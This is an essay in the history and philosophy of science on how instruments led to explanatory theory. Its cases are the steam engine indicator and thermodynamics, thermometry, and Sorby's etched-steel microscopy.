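# How new instruments and measurements lead to explanatory theory

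## What an instrument contributes to an explanation

People drained mines with steam engines, hardened steel and flew early aircraft before anyone could explain well why these things worked. The same is now true of neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence. Engineers know how to train them to do useful work but mostly cannot explain how the trained networks do it. In several of the older cases, the explanation came after somebody built a device that showed what was happening inside the engine, the metal or the air. It is harder than it looks to judge how much credit the device deserves for the explanation.

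The steam engine indicator, the metallurgical microscope, X-ray diffraction, the wind tunnel and the spectroscope are all instruments in the sense that they turn some state of a system into a record people can read. *Perspectival Instruments* (Creţu, 2022) defines instruments more narrowly, as apparatus for investigating nature. The wider definition includes procedures, and it should, because a procedure can produce much of the record. In ptychography, a kind of microscopy, the microscope takes many slightly displaced images of one object. Each is a blur to the eye, and a computer algorithm builds the picture from the whole set. The draft chapter *Experience Generalized* (2025) uses this case to argue that an instrument needs only an unbroken physical connection to the thing under study and a result from which somebody can infer its properties. It doesn't need a human eye or a familiar picture.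 On one early type of radar screen, for example, the height of a blip gave the distance to an object, and nothing on the screen looked like the object.

### Data and phenomena

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data, which are records, from phenomena, which are stable, repeatable effects in the world that people infer from data.

Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. Repeated thermometer readings of the same sample differ slightly even when the equipment works properly, and these scattered readings are the data. If the small disturbances that cause the scatter are independent, roughly equal in size, additive, and as likely to push a reading up as down, the readings form roughly a bell curve. Their mean is then a good estimate of the true melting point, about 327 degrees Celsius, though perhaps no single reading equals the mean. A theory of molecular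 structure can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why the third reading was slightly high, since that depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and the attention of the person reading it.

The same gap exists on a much larger scale in particle physics. In 1973 physicists detected weak neutral currents, interactions in which particles exchange a short-lived particle called the Z⁰. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the data were about 290,000 photographs of a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave tracks. The physicists took roughly 100 of the photographs as evidence. At NAL, an American accelerator laboratory, the data were patterns of discharge in electronic detectors, and physicists took 8 of the roughly 330 records from the crucial run as evidence. The two sets of data looked nothing alike, but both were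 evidence of the same phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward expect any real phenomenon to be detectable through different kinds of data. If an effect turns up in only one specialised body of data, or changes with the details of the detection, they suspect an artifact, a feature of the record that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis.

Their further claim, that theories explain phenomena and not data, usually holds but has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of noise in electronic detectors. Cooling the detector reduces thermal noise but not shot noise, which occurs because light arrives in separate photons. The remedy for shot noise is to collect more light. So the experimenter has to explain the flaws in her data before she can fix them. Outliers need explaining too. In April 1912 the physicist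 Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his measurements of one oil drop, then found that they gave an aberrant value for the fundamental electric charge and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or his reason for excluding it.

### Formulas and explanations

An empirical regularity often comes between a phenomenon and its explanation. It is a rule or formula that fits measurements without explaining why it holds. For example, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and John Dalton reported in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction of their initial volume for the same rise in temperature. An explanatory theory derives phenomena or regularities from underlying causes or principles, and it predicts new ones.

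The demand for new predictions matters because a false theory can yield a true formula. In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a good law for gases from the false theory that heat is a material substance, caloric, which sits in the molecules of a gas and makes them repel each other. The lecture slides for NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce his derivation from the book of the same name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. If ρ is the density of the gas and c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule, Laplace's assumptions give the pressure as P = K₁ρ²c² and the temperature as T = K₂ρc², where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates c and leaves P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so at constant pressure the volume grows in proportion to the temperature.

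### What the instrument supplies, and when

People who credit an instrument with leading to a theory can mean different things. Sometimes they mean that the instrument revealed a new phenomenon. Galileo had no theory that predicted moons around Jupiter, but through a telescope he saw three or four stars in a straight line near the planet and concluded from further observation that they were its moons.

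An instrument can also represent a known process in a form that people can reason with. Hermann von Helmholtz wanted to know how fast an impulse travels along a nerve, but the time was too short to perceive. He arranged a circuit so that the current deflected a galvanometer needle, and assumed that the deflection was proportional to how long the current flowed. He could then read the duration from the needle's angle. A steam engine indicator also produces such a representation, the indicator diagram, which is a closed curve of pressure against piston position.

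An instrument can also test existing theories against each other. In the early 1800s two schools of caloric theory disagreed about the temperature of a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc had taken it to be exactly halfway between the two. Dalton argued that it must be higher, and René-Just Haüy that it must be lower. A thermometer that both men trusted would have shown that at least one of them was wrong, but they did not have one.

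The photographs that revealed neutral currents in 1973 confirmed a prediction. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam had already devised a theory uniting the weak force with electromagnetism, and the photographs gave physicists crucial evidence for it.

The order of events is separate from the kind of contribution an instrument makes. Jupiter's moons are an instrument-first case because the instrument showed something no theory had predicted. Neutral currents are theory-first because theory predicted them before an instrument detected them. The expansion of gases is regularity-first because measurement produced a formula that a sound theory explained only later. These labels depend on which instrument and which theory one picks, and a long history can contain all three orders.

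Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, thought that quantitative measurement nearly always follows theory. By his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarises, scientists usually accept a law long before they can measure well enough to test it, and then judge the new measuring method by whether it agrees with the law. Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight clashed at first with some of the best measurements available. Chemists improved their technique by assuming the law. If Kuhn is right about such cases, then a measurement can look like independent support for a theory and owe its accuracy to that same theory. (Whether tools or concepts drive science in general is a wider dispute.)

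### Why a reading needs theory

A measurement gives the observer a fact about the instrument, such as the digits on a display or the position of a needle. The encyclopedia's entry on measurement calls this an indication and distinguishes it from an outcome, which is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 grams, plus or minus 1 gram. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions. A measuring rod lengthens as it warms, for example, so an accurate length requires a correction based on an equation for thermal expansion. Brain scanning involves several such steps. The scanner detects radio signals from protons, software estimates blood oxygen from the signals, and researchers infer nerve cell activity from the oxygen.

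Most philosophers no longer see a measurement's reliance on assumptions as a serious problem. Correct assumptions do no harm, and without any assumptions we couldn't interpret a recorded number. Creţu notes that the difficult cases are those in which the theory of the instrument and the theory of the phenomenon depend on each other for support.

Measuring temperature raises what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. An investigator wants to know a quantity X, here temperature, that she cannot observe directly, so she infers it from a quantity Y that she can observe, here the height of a column of mercury. For that she needs a law X = f(Y), for example that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check the law she would need values of both X and Y, but she built the thermometer to find X. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's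 remark that there was no thermometer to settle the question before the first one existed.

This was a practical difficulty because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 in melting ice and 100 at the boiling point of water, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water reads 26. Setting the upper mark also required care, since water can get hotter than its ordinary boiling point without boiling. According to another set of NYU slides, Henry Cavendish advised keeping the thermometer out of the water and exposing it only to the steam.

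In 1772 De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts, calculating what the temperature ought to be, and looking for the liquid that came closest. His scale had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. Where the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, spirit 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which Dalton and Haüy both denied. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reading of 38.6 came from a small fault in the mercury or from a mixture that really was cooler than halfway, as Haüy said it should be.

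Ernst Mach concluded that asking which fluid expands evenly is meaningless until people pick a standard fluid by convention. His view is consistent, but it makes the history seem odd, because scientists kept replacing their standards for empirical reasons and thought the new ones were more accurate.

### Getting round the circle

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question than De Luc's: whether thermometers of one type agree with each other, rather than whether any substance expands evenly. He called this test comparability. Mercury thermometers failed it, because when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Two that Regnault filled to quite different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340 degrees.

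Regnault's comparability test assumes very little, chiefly that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Because it assumes so little, it also proves less than one might want. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, but had not shown that it was correct. If two types of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed with each other, comparability could not have settled which was right. Regnault also used mercury thermometers in his apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, where there was little air and mercury's faults were mild enough not to matter much.

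Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for using a flawed tool to build a better one, so that each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and also corrects it. People started from sensations of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expand roughly in step with those sensations, and made thermoscopes, which compare degrees of heat without putting numbers on them. They trusted the thermoscope because it mostly agreed with their sensations, then used it to correct those sensations where the two disagreed. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer in summer.

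NYU's slides on the later chapters of *Inventing Temperature* give a small example of the procedure. When Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit mixed fluids, the vessel's starting temperature affected his results. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the finished mixture, but that was what he wanted to measure. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature, and repeating the experiment. Each round reduces the error without requiring the experimenter to know the mixture's final temperature in advance.

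Chang himself says that this kind of progress, in which instruments come to agree, cannot mean a closer approach to truth, because nobody has separate access to the truth for comparison. Isaac thinks this concedes too much. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin got it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Millikan measured the charge of one electron with his oil drops and divided it into the known charge of a mole of electrons. The jiggling that Perrin used as evidence was a source of noise in Millikan's experiment, yet they arrived at about the same number. Since neither method assumed that number, it is hard to see what could have produced the agreement except the world. But both methods did assume that matter comes in particles, so by Isaac's own account the agreement supports the value much more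 directly than it supports the particle theory.

Isaac's argument seems stronger, at least where the methods rest on different theories. The same idea underlies ordinary calibration, the checking of an instrument against cases with known answers. A mercury thermometer can fairly test whether things expand when heated if someone has first calibrated it against an instrument that does not depend on the expansion of mercury, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer.

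### What it means to trigger a theory

The fact that an instrument came before a theory does not show that it triggered the theory, since many other things came before it too. To be testable, the claim must be counterfactual, meaning that without the instrument, the theory would have come later or in a different form. An instrument's reliability is also counterfactual. An ammeter is reliable because its needle would have pointed elsewhere if the current had been different. Anyone can check this by changing the current, but nobody can check the spectroscope's effect on theory by rerunning the nineteenth century without it.

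The evidence therefore has to be indirect. The most useful evidence about timing is that someone reached the theory without the instrument, or that the theory was in print before the instrument produced anything relevant. By that standard, the bubble chamber did not trigger Weinberg and Salam's theory. It may not even have been needed to discover neutral currents, since NAL found them independently with a different kind of detector. Without the CERN photographs, the discovery would probably have been delayed only a little.

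Judging whether an instrument shaped the form of a theory takes other evidence. It helps to know whether the theory's central quantities are the ones the instrument recorded, whether the theory's inventors argued from those records in their first papers, and whether people without the instrument wrote down the same ideas in different terms. If another available device would have produced an equivalent record, the credit belongs to the kind of measurement and not to the particular machine.

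## The steam engine indicator and thermodynamics

The steam in an engine works inside a closed iron cylinder, so nobody can see whether it enters too late or stays too long. By about 1790 the firm of Matthew Boulton and James Watt had a gauge that showed the steam's pressure. Steam from the engine entered a much smaller cylinder and pushed a piston against a spring. A pointer attached to the piston moved along a scale as the pressure rose and fell. The gauge showed the highest and lowest pressures but did not record how the pressure changed between them.

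The firm introduced a recording version in 1796 to help its staff adjust engine valves, according to the Science Museum Group's *Watt's steam engine indicator*. The museum credits the crucial changes to John Southern, one of Watt's employees, who replaced the pointer with a pencil and put a sheet of paper behind it on a sliding board. A cord connected the board to a moving part of the engine, so the board slid sideways in step with the piston, on a smaller scale, and a weight pulled it back. The pencil's height gave the pressure, and its place along the paper gave the position of the piston. Over a full engine cycle, the pencil drew a closed curve, the indicator diagram, which engineers also called a card.

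An engineer could learn a lot from the curve's shape. If the steam valve opened late, for instance, the line at the start of the stroke slanted instead of rising steeply, because the piston had begun to move before the pressure built up. The area inside the curve turned out to matter more, since it measures the work the steam does on the piston in one cycle.

### Why the area is work

Work is force times distance. Steam at pressure p exerts a force pA on a piston of area A, so it does work pA dx when it moves the piston a short distance dx. Since A dx is the small volume dV that the piston sweeps out, the work is p dV.

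On the outward stroke the volume grows from V₁ to V₂ while the steam pushes at a pressure P₁, which changes along the way. On the return stroke the piston has to drive the used steam out against a lower pressure P₂, and this costs some of the work back. The net work per cycle is

W = ∫ (P₁ − P₂) dV, taken from V₁ to V₂.

P₁ is the height of the upper part of the curve and P₂ is the height of the lower part, so the integral is the area between the two parts.

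To find an engine's power, an engineer divides the area of the diagram by its length to get an average height, then uses the known stiffness of the spring to convert that height into a mean pressure. Suppose the mean pressure is 7 pounds per square inch, the piston is 24 inches in diameter, with an area of 452 square inches, and steam drives it in both directions for a total of 200 feet a minute. The mean force is 7 × 452 = 3,164 pounds, and the work is 3,164 × 200 = 632,800 foot-pounds a minute. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so the steam delivers about 19 horsepower to the piston. Friction in the engine reduces the power that reaches the machinery.

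### Carnot's theory, without the diagram

Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, began with Sadi Carnot's *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), which doesn't use the indicator diagram. In the popular version of the history, though, Watt's instrument produced the diagram and the diagram led to thermodynamics. Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, calls the diagram a "Precursor of Thermodynamic Work" and argues that in the early Industrial Revolution technical innovation came before science and prepared the way for it. The dates are consistent with that order of events.

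Carnot, a French engineer, wanted to know the most work a given quantity of heat could yield, and whether some other fluid, such as alcohol vapour, would do better than steam. He concluded that the fluid makes no difference to the maximum, which depends only on the temperatures of the source that supplies the heat and the sink that receives it.

Carnot's argument starts with an imaginary engine that runs equally well backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold sink to the hot source. If some other engine could get more work from the same heat, it could drive the reversible engine backwards to return all the heat to the source, and still have work left over. The pair would then produce work forever from nothing, which he took to be impossible. So between the same two temperatures, no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one, and all reversible engines must get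 the same amount.

Heat that flows from a hot body straight into a much colder one does no work, and the flow won't run backwards. A reversible engine must therefore avoid it. Carnot described a cycle of four steps that does so:

1. The fluid expands at the temperature of the source while it takes in heat.
2. It expands further with no heat entering or leaving, and cools to the temperature of the sink.
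3. Something compresses it at that lower temperature while it gives up heat.
4. Further compression, again with no exchange of heat, warms it to its starting point.

Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, notes that Carnot presented his work mostly through numerical examples and put the calculus into one long footnote.

Sadi Carnot may have taken the idea of reversibility from his father, Lazare, rather than from the indicator. *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton 2022) traces it to Lazare's 1783 essay on machines in general. Lazare wanted one theory for every machine that transmits motion, including levers, pulleys and pumps. He built it on collisions between hard bodies, which do not rebound and so lose some of their motion. He concluded that the most efficient machines avoid shocks and move in ways that could equally well be reversed. In Sadi's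 theory, sudden drops in temperature take the place of the shocks.

Norton has little direct evidence that Sadi Carnot and his father, Lazare, collaborated. They lived mostly apart, and their one known visit, in 1821, lasted a few weeks. Norton relies on the resemblance between their theories, and concedes that nobody can know whether Sadi would have found his own without his father's. Still, the resemblance is close and specific, and nothing in Sadi's argument requires a record of the pressure at each point of the stroke. Baracca also traces a line from John Smeaton's experiments on waterwheels through Lazare to Sadi.

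Steam engines gave Carnot his problem, and Watt's separate condenser gave him a cold reservoir to contrast with the hot boiler, which Saslow thinks made the analysis possible. But if we judge whether an instrument triggered a theory by whether someone reached the theory without it, the indicator did not trigger this one.

### Where Clapeyron got his drawing

In 1834 another French engineer, Émile Clapeyron, drew Carnot's four steps as a closed curve of pressure against volume. The curve looks like an indicator diagram for an ideal engine, and the area inside it is again the work. Clapeyron may have copied the idea from an indicator.

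Clapeyron could not easily have used indicator diagrams much earlier. Boulton and Watt kept the indicator secret among their own staff, and no description appeared in print until 1822. The English engineer John Farey saw someone take an indicator diagram in Russia, and Clapeyron worked in St Petersburg during the 1820s. Clapeyron could plausibly have seen a diagram there too, or read about one, but no known record shows that he did.

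He may not have needed to. Anyone who knew the gas laws could plot the pressure of a gas against its volume. Watt's 1782 patent contains a diagram of the pressure throughout the stroke, which the Science Museum Group judges clearly came from calculation. So people were drawing pressure against the stroke about fourteen years before Southern recorded it with a pencil.

The best testimony for the indicator's influence is the Scottish engineer William Rankine's *On the Geometrical Representation of the Expansive Action of Heat* (1854). It opens by crediting Watt with the first geometrical diagram of how heat makes a substance expand and do work, and treats that diagram as the model for all later ones. This is good evidence of how a leading theorist thought about the diagram in 1854, but weaker evidence about Clapeyron twenty years earlier, especially as Rankine was unsure whether Carnot or Clapeyron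 had first used such diagrams in theoretical work.

Watt was probably not thinking along these lines. He and his Scottish friends regarded the study of steam and heat as chemistry, and he took heat to be a material substance. He seems to have used the indicator partly to measure an engine's work and partly to gauge the elasticity of the steam. Other records place the first recording indicator in the mid-1790s. One engraved with the date 1785 once made him look further ahead of his time than he was, but that date is therefore either a forgery or folklore.

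### What the diagram was good for

Whatever its origin, Clapeyron's drawing let people obtain results by comparing areas. Boiling water is a simple example. While water boils at a fixed temperature, its pressure stays constant, so the change from water to steam is a horizontal line on the diagram. Let v be the increase in volume when one pound of water becomes steam, and H the latent heat, the heat required for this change.

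Now imagine a Carnot cycle in which the water boils at one temperature and the steam condenses at a temperature lower by a tiny amount dt, where the pressure is lower by dp. The cycle is a thin strip of length v and height dp, so the work is v dp. The fraction of the heat that becomes work is v dp/H. By Carnot's argument this fraction must be the same for every substance at that temperature. Saslow writes Clapeyron's result as W/Q = dt/C(t), where W is the work, Q is the heat taken in, and C(t) is a function of temperature that Clapeyron could not derive. Later work identified C(t) with the absolute temperature, the temperature measured from absolute zero. If t now stands for absolute temperature and H is in units of work, the result becomes

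H = v t (dp/dt).

Besides testing thermometers, Regnault had measured the pressure at which water boils at different temperatures, and water's latent heat. That left v as the only unknown. Rankine's *On the Thermo-Dynamic Theory of Steam-Engines with Dry Saturated Steam* (1859) gives formulas for the pressure and the latent heat. With his constants, the equation gives a volume of about 26.3 cubic feet for a pound of steam at the ordinary boiling point. Modern steam tables give 26.8.

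Rankine carried the method further by making areas represent heat as well as work. He thought diagrams conveyed the principles more clearly than words and algebra alone. He wanted to use them to solve new problems, but he also used them to illustrate results he had already proved by other means. The diagram probably made thermodynamics quicker to develop and easier to teach, but it is harder to show that any of the main results depended on it.

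### Clausius and Thomson

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked in Regnault's Paris laboratory in 1845 and 1846 and learned of Carnot's theory from Clapeyron's paper. Regnault's air thermometers relied on the properties of a particular substance. Carnot's theory offered Thomson a way to avoid this, since the efficiency of a reversible engine does not depend on the fluid inside it. In 1848 he proposed to define temperature by that efficiency. More than one scale fit this definition. His first was, in effect, the logarithm of the gas-thermometer scale, and in 1851 he changed to one that agreed with the gas thermometer.

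A more serious problem was Carnot's assumption that heat is never created or destroyed. He thought it drove an engine by passing from hot to cold, much as falling water drives a wheel. But James Joule's experiments on friction indicated that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, with 772 foot-pounds of work warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Thomson resisted at first, because he saw no evidence that heat could be turned completely into work.

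In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius gave up the premise that heat is conserved but kept Carnot's conclusion. He replaced that premise with two others: energy is conserved, and heat does not pass from a cold body to a hot one if nothing else changes. Thomson accepted the conservation of energy in 1851 and organized thermodynamics around two laws.

In the new theory, the area of the closed curve represents both the work done and the heat that disappears in the engine. In Carnot's theory, it represented only the work, and no heat disappeared. The indicator measures work but not heat, so no indicator diagram by itself could have shown which theory was correct.

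Clausius's next step was to show that a reversible engine working between absolute temperatures T₁ and T₂ obeys

Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ = 0,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities of heat exchanged at each temperature, positive when the engine takes heat in and negative when it gives heat out. In 1854 he extended this to any reversible cycle by treating it as a large number of narrow Carnot cycles side by side. Neighbouring cycles share a boundary along which no heat enters or leaves, and they cross it in opposite directions, so only the outer edge counts. The sum becomes ∮ dQ/T = 0. It follows that dQ/T measures the change in some quantity that depends only on the present state of the substance and not on how it got there. Clausius named this quantity entropy in 1865.

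The theory also made predictions. Clausius and Rankine independently worked out that if steam expands and does work without receiving heat, some of it must condense. Engineers had long found water in their cylinders and had supposed that it all came from the boiler with the steam. By 1859, according to Rankine, experience with working engines had shown that in cylinders without steam jackets, most of the water formed during expansion. A steam jacket surrounds the cylinder with hot steam and largely prevents this condensation. In 1850, the theory also implied that the specific heat of air at constant pressure should be about 0.24 times that of water. Regnault measured 0.238 in 1853.

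### The missing steam

Engineers could also use the indicator to estimate how much steam a cylinder contained. The diagram gave the pressure at a chosen point of the stroke, and the position of the piston gave the volume. Engineers used Regnault's measurements to calculate the density of steam at that pressure, then multiplied it by the volume to get the weight. They compared this with the weight of water fed to the boiler for each stroke. The cylinder regularly seemed to contain less steam than the boiler had supplied, and they called the difference the missing quantity.

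Thermodynamics explained some of the missing steam. The letters in *Steam-Engine Trials* (Bodmer, Clark, Cotterill and colleagues, 1888) about experiments by the engineer Willans include a worked case in which about 21.5 percent of the feed-water was missing by the end of the stroke. Bodmer calculated that about 9 percent of the steam would have condensed even in a perfectly insulated cylinder, because it had expanded and done work. So only a little more than half of the missing quantity was due to faults in the real engine, whereas an engineer without the theory would have blamed the cylinder for all of it.

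The metal of the cylinder was the obvious possible cause of the rest. Each exhaust stroke cools the walls, and the next charge of steam condenses on them. Gustave-Adolphe Hirn, an Alsatian physicist and engineer, was well placed to study this. *Gustave-Adolphe Hirn (1815–90)* (Papanelopoulou, 2006) describes how he investigated heat for the needs of his own factory and independently arrived at the mechanical equivalent of heat, the rate of exchange between heat and work that Joule measured. In 1873 and 1875 Hirn directed trials at Logelbach on a single-cylinder engine without a steam jacket.

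The Belgian engineer Dwelshauvers-Dery later used eight of these trials to calculate how heat moved between the steam and the metal. By his account in *Steam-Engine Trials*, he divided the stroke into short steps and applied the conservation of energy to each:

heat passed to the metal = energy of the steam before − energy after − work done.

He obtained the work directly from the diagram and calculated the energy from the pressures and volumes it recorded. In most of the trials he found that the steam heated the metal strongly at the start of admission, that the metal began returning heat before the steam supply closed, and that water on the walls evaporated during the exhaust and cooled them again.

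This ingenious use of the record required assumptions. Dwelshauvers-Dery had to treat the steam and water as a uniform mixture, though he thought they probably were not, and he followed Hirn in assuming that no water stayed in the cylinder from one stroke to the next. Willans thought that water lodged in the corners of the cylinder was the main cause of condensation. Clark replied that Hirn had already refuted a similar idea. The American naval engineer Isherwood held that the work of expansion was the primary cause of condensation and that the metal only passed the effect on. The diagrams and feed measurements alone did not settle the matter, because more than one explanation fitted them.

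### Errors in the indicator

Engineers also had reason to suspect the indicator itself. Its pencil and piston have weight and rest on a spring, so a sudden rise in pressure can make them overshoot and bounce. Friction makes the pencil lag, so the recorded pressure is too low while the pressure rises and too high while it falls. If the cord stretches, the indicator records the pressure against the wrong position of the engine's piston. These errors affect the estimate of the missing steam. For instance, if the pencil sticks during expansion, the recorded pressure is too high, and the engineer overestimates how much steam the cylinder holds.

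The problem grew as engines became faster. Replacing the sliding board with a turning drum made the instrument usable at up to about forty revolutions a minute, but Willans ran his engine at up to 400, so the pencil had to draw the whole curve in 0.15 seconds. Makers responded with smaller, lighter instruments. The engineer Bryan Donkin complained in *Steam-Engine Trials* that diagrams had shrunk since Watt's day as speeds rose, and that small ones were harder to read accurately.

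Osborne Reynolds wrote a theory of the indicator and of the errors in its diagrams, reprinted in *Papers on mechanical and physical subjects* (Reynolds, 1900). *Experiments on the Steam-Engine Indicator* (Brightmore, 1886) reports the companion experiments. By then engineers recognized that the indicator's own motion needed explaining, much as experimenters had learned that the thermometer's behavior did.

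### Measuring the cylinder walls

Hugh Callendar and John Nicolson tried to settle the question of condensation by measuring the temperature of the cylinder's metal. *On the Law of Condensation of Steam* (1897) describes their experiments at McGill University in Montreal in the summer of 1895. They bored holes from the outside of the cylinder to within a few hundredths of an inch of its inner surface and attached a wrought-iron wire at the bottom of each. The junction between the wire and the cast-iron cylinder produced a small voltage that depended on temperature, so the cylinder was part of the thermometer. A rotating switch connected the circuit for only a brief, chosen moment in each revolution. By changing the moment, they could follow the temperature of the metal through the cycle to nearly a tenth of a degree.

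The temperature of the metal's surface varied far less than that of the steam. Earlier theories had been based on the assumption that the two varied equally. At 100 revolutions a minute, the temperature of the metal 0.01 inch below the surface of the cylinder cover varied by only 4.3 degrees Fahrenheit. The largest variation in all the trials, at 44 revolutions a minute, was 13.5 degrees at a depth of 0.037 inch in the side wall, which implied a variation of about 20 degrees at the surface. Even then the surface reached only about 301 degrees, while the steam was at 328.

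Callendar and Nicolson inferred that steam can condense on metal only at a limited rate, proportional to the difference in temperature between the two. Their law gives about 27 pounds of steam an hour on each square foot of surface when the difference is 10 degrees. The film of grease they found on the metal was too thin to explain the limit. It was less than a thousandth of an inch thick, and it would have had to be at least 0.02 inch.

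They also checked the indicator against a thermometer of very fine platinum wire, mounted on the piston, that measured the steam's temperature directly. They compared its readings with the temperatures calculated from the indicator's pressure readings. The two usually agreed to within about five degrees, with the platinum reading higher while steam was entering and two or three degrees lower during expansion. They thought the differences were too large to be caused by lag in the indicator, because the engine was running slowly and they had tested the indicators for friction and slack. They suspected that expanding steam briefly falls below the temperature at which it should condense. If so, the disagreement came from the steam itself, though they admitted that pressure differences within the cylinder might also explain it.

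The wall temperatures implied that about 0.65 pounds of steam condensed each minute up to a point shortly after the steam supply closed, far too little to account for the missing steam. So they looked for leaks by blocking the passages into the cylinder with lead, driving the sliding valve with an electric motor and collecting the steam that got past it. The valve leaked about 3 pounds an hour for every pound per square inch of pressure difference. At 90 pounds per square inch that is 4.5 pounds a minute, about seven times the condensation. In the slowest trials the leak amounted to roughly two thirds of the water fed to the boiler. Once they subtracted the leak, the amount of steam still missing agreed well with the condensation predicted from the wall temperatures.

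The agreement depends on a very large correction, and this engine had an unusually large valve meant for much higher speeds. But smaller valves on another engine also leaked when they moved, including one that was tight at rest, so the usual leak test, done with the engine stopped, was almost worthless. Callendar and Nicolson also applied their law to published figures for the ship *Ville de Douvres*, where 12,000 pounds of steam an hour were unaccounted for in the high-pressure cylinder. Condensation could explain at most 6,300 pounds of that, and they thought a leaking valve or piston probably caused the rest.

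In the McGill engine, most of the missing steam never entered the cylinder. It leaked past the valve straight into the exhaust. Engineers had spent decades explaining missing steam by what happened inside the cylinder. The indicator diagrams from the McGill trials were regular and showed no trace of the leak.

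## Etched steel under the microscope and the problem of hardening

A smith who heats steel to redness and plunges it into cold water gets a hard, brittle metal. If he lets the same piece cool slowly, it stays soft enough to file. The Bureau of Standards' *Structure and Related Properties of Metals* (1921) notes that a medium-carbon steel can range from almost impossible to machine to fairly soft and ductile, with no change in its chemical composition. The difference had to come from how the iron and carbon were arranged, but nobody could watch the inside of a steel bar while it hardened.

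People had long studied steel by looking at its broken surfaces. The French naturalist Réaumur examined fractures under a microscope in 1722. But a sudden break tends to follow the weakest planes in the metal, so the broken surface is a poor sample of the whole. A cut and polished surface is a better sample, but before etching it shows only a reflection.

### Polish, acid and reflected light

Etching a metal with dilute acid makes its microstructure, the pattern of its grains and phases, visible under a microscope. Grains are small crystals packed together, and a phase is a uniform material with its own composition and properties. A metal often contains more than one phase. The acid attacks the phases at different rates and also attacks the boundaries between grains. When light shines down on the etched surface, smooth areas reflect it back into the microscope and look bright, while roughened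 areas and grooves scatter it and look dark.

The Sheffield geologist Henry Clifton Sorby worked out the procedure in 1863. *The metallurgical work of Henry Clifton Sorby and an annotated catalogue* (Edyvean and Hammond, 1997) describes how he filed a sample smooth, ground it by hand on a glass plate with a fine abrasive powder, and polished it with jeweller's rouge on leather. He then etched it with 1 percent nitric acid, washed and dried it, and sealed it under a cover glass.

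The appearance of a prepared specimen can be misleading. Desch's *Metallography* (1913) describes experiments by George Beilby which showed that polishing smears a thin film of metal across the surface. The film can hide scratches, which reappear when the acid dissolves it. Nearly pure iron and iron carbide can also be confused, because both can look white. Metallurgists told the two apart with boiling sodium picrate, which blackens only the carbide.

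### What Sorby brought from rocks

Sorby had made his name by cutting rocks into slices thin enough for light to pass through and identifying the minerals inside. Steel is opaque at any practical thickness, so he had to change the lighting, but he kept the thin sections, the glass mounts, and the idea that a solid which looks uniform may be a mixture of distinct substances. Looking back in 1897, he said his real finding was that irons and steels are varying mixtures of this kind, built much like igneous rock.

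Meteorites led Sorby from rocks to metal. In 1808 the Austrian Aloys von Widmanstätten found that some meteorites, when polished and etched, show a pattern of interlocking plates visible to the naked eye. On 28 July 1863 Sorby wrote in his diary that he had discovered the same pattern in a piece of Swedish iron. He may have been wrong, since Edyvean and Hammond identified the slide he was almost certainly describing, and the small part of it that is still legible shows no such pattern.

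His other early observations were sounder. He distinguished three crystalline substances in steel made by baking iron with carbon. Two dissolved readily in dilute nitric acid, but the acid barely touched the third. The third therefore stood out in relief, so he could ink the steel and print from it like a woodcut. He also had photographs taken at nine times life size.

### Twenty years of neglect

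Sorby stopped this work in early 1865, and hardly anyone took it up, partly because he gave short talks and exhibited prints but published no full account until the 1880s. The work was also slow and expensive. One specimen of a hard iron alloy later cost £5 to grind, when the labourer doing it earned £1 a week. Few people thought the work useful. Sorby recalled that if he had suggested examining a rail with a microscope after a railway accident, people would have thought him "a fit man to send to an asylum".

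Lighting was the technical obstacle. Sorby lit his specimens with a curved reflector at the side or with a small mirror between the lens and the metal, but high-power lenses sit too close to the specimen to leave room for either. By January 1866, the London instrument maker Richard Beck had a device that put a tilted piece of thin glass above the lens and sent the light down through the lens. Microscopists used it to examine beetle scales, insect hairs and diatoms. Sorby must have known of it, but he did not try it on steel until the autumn of 1885.

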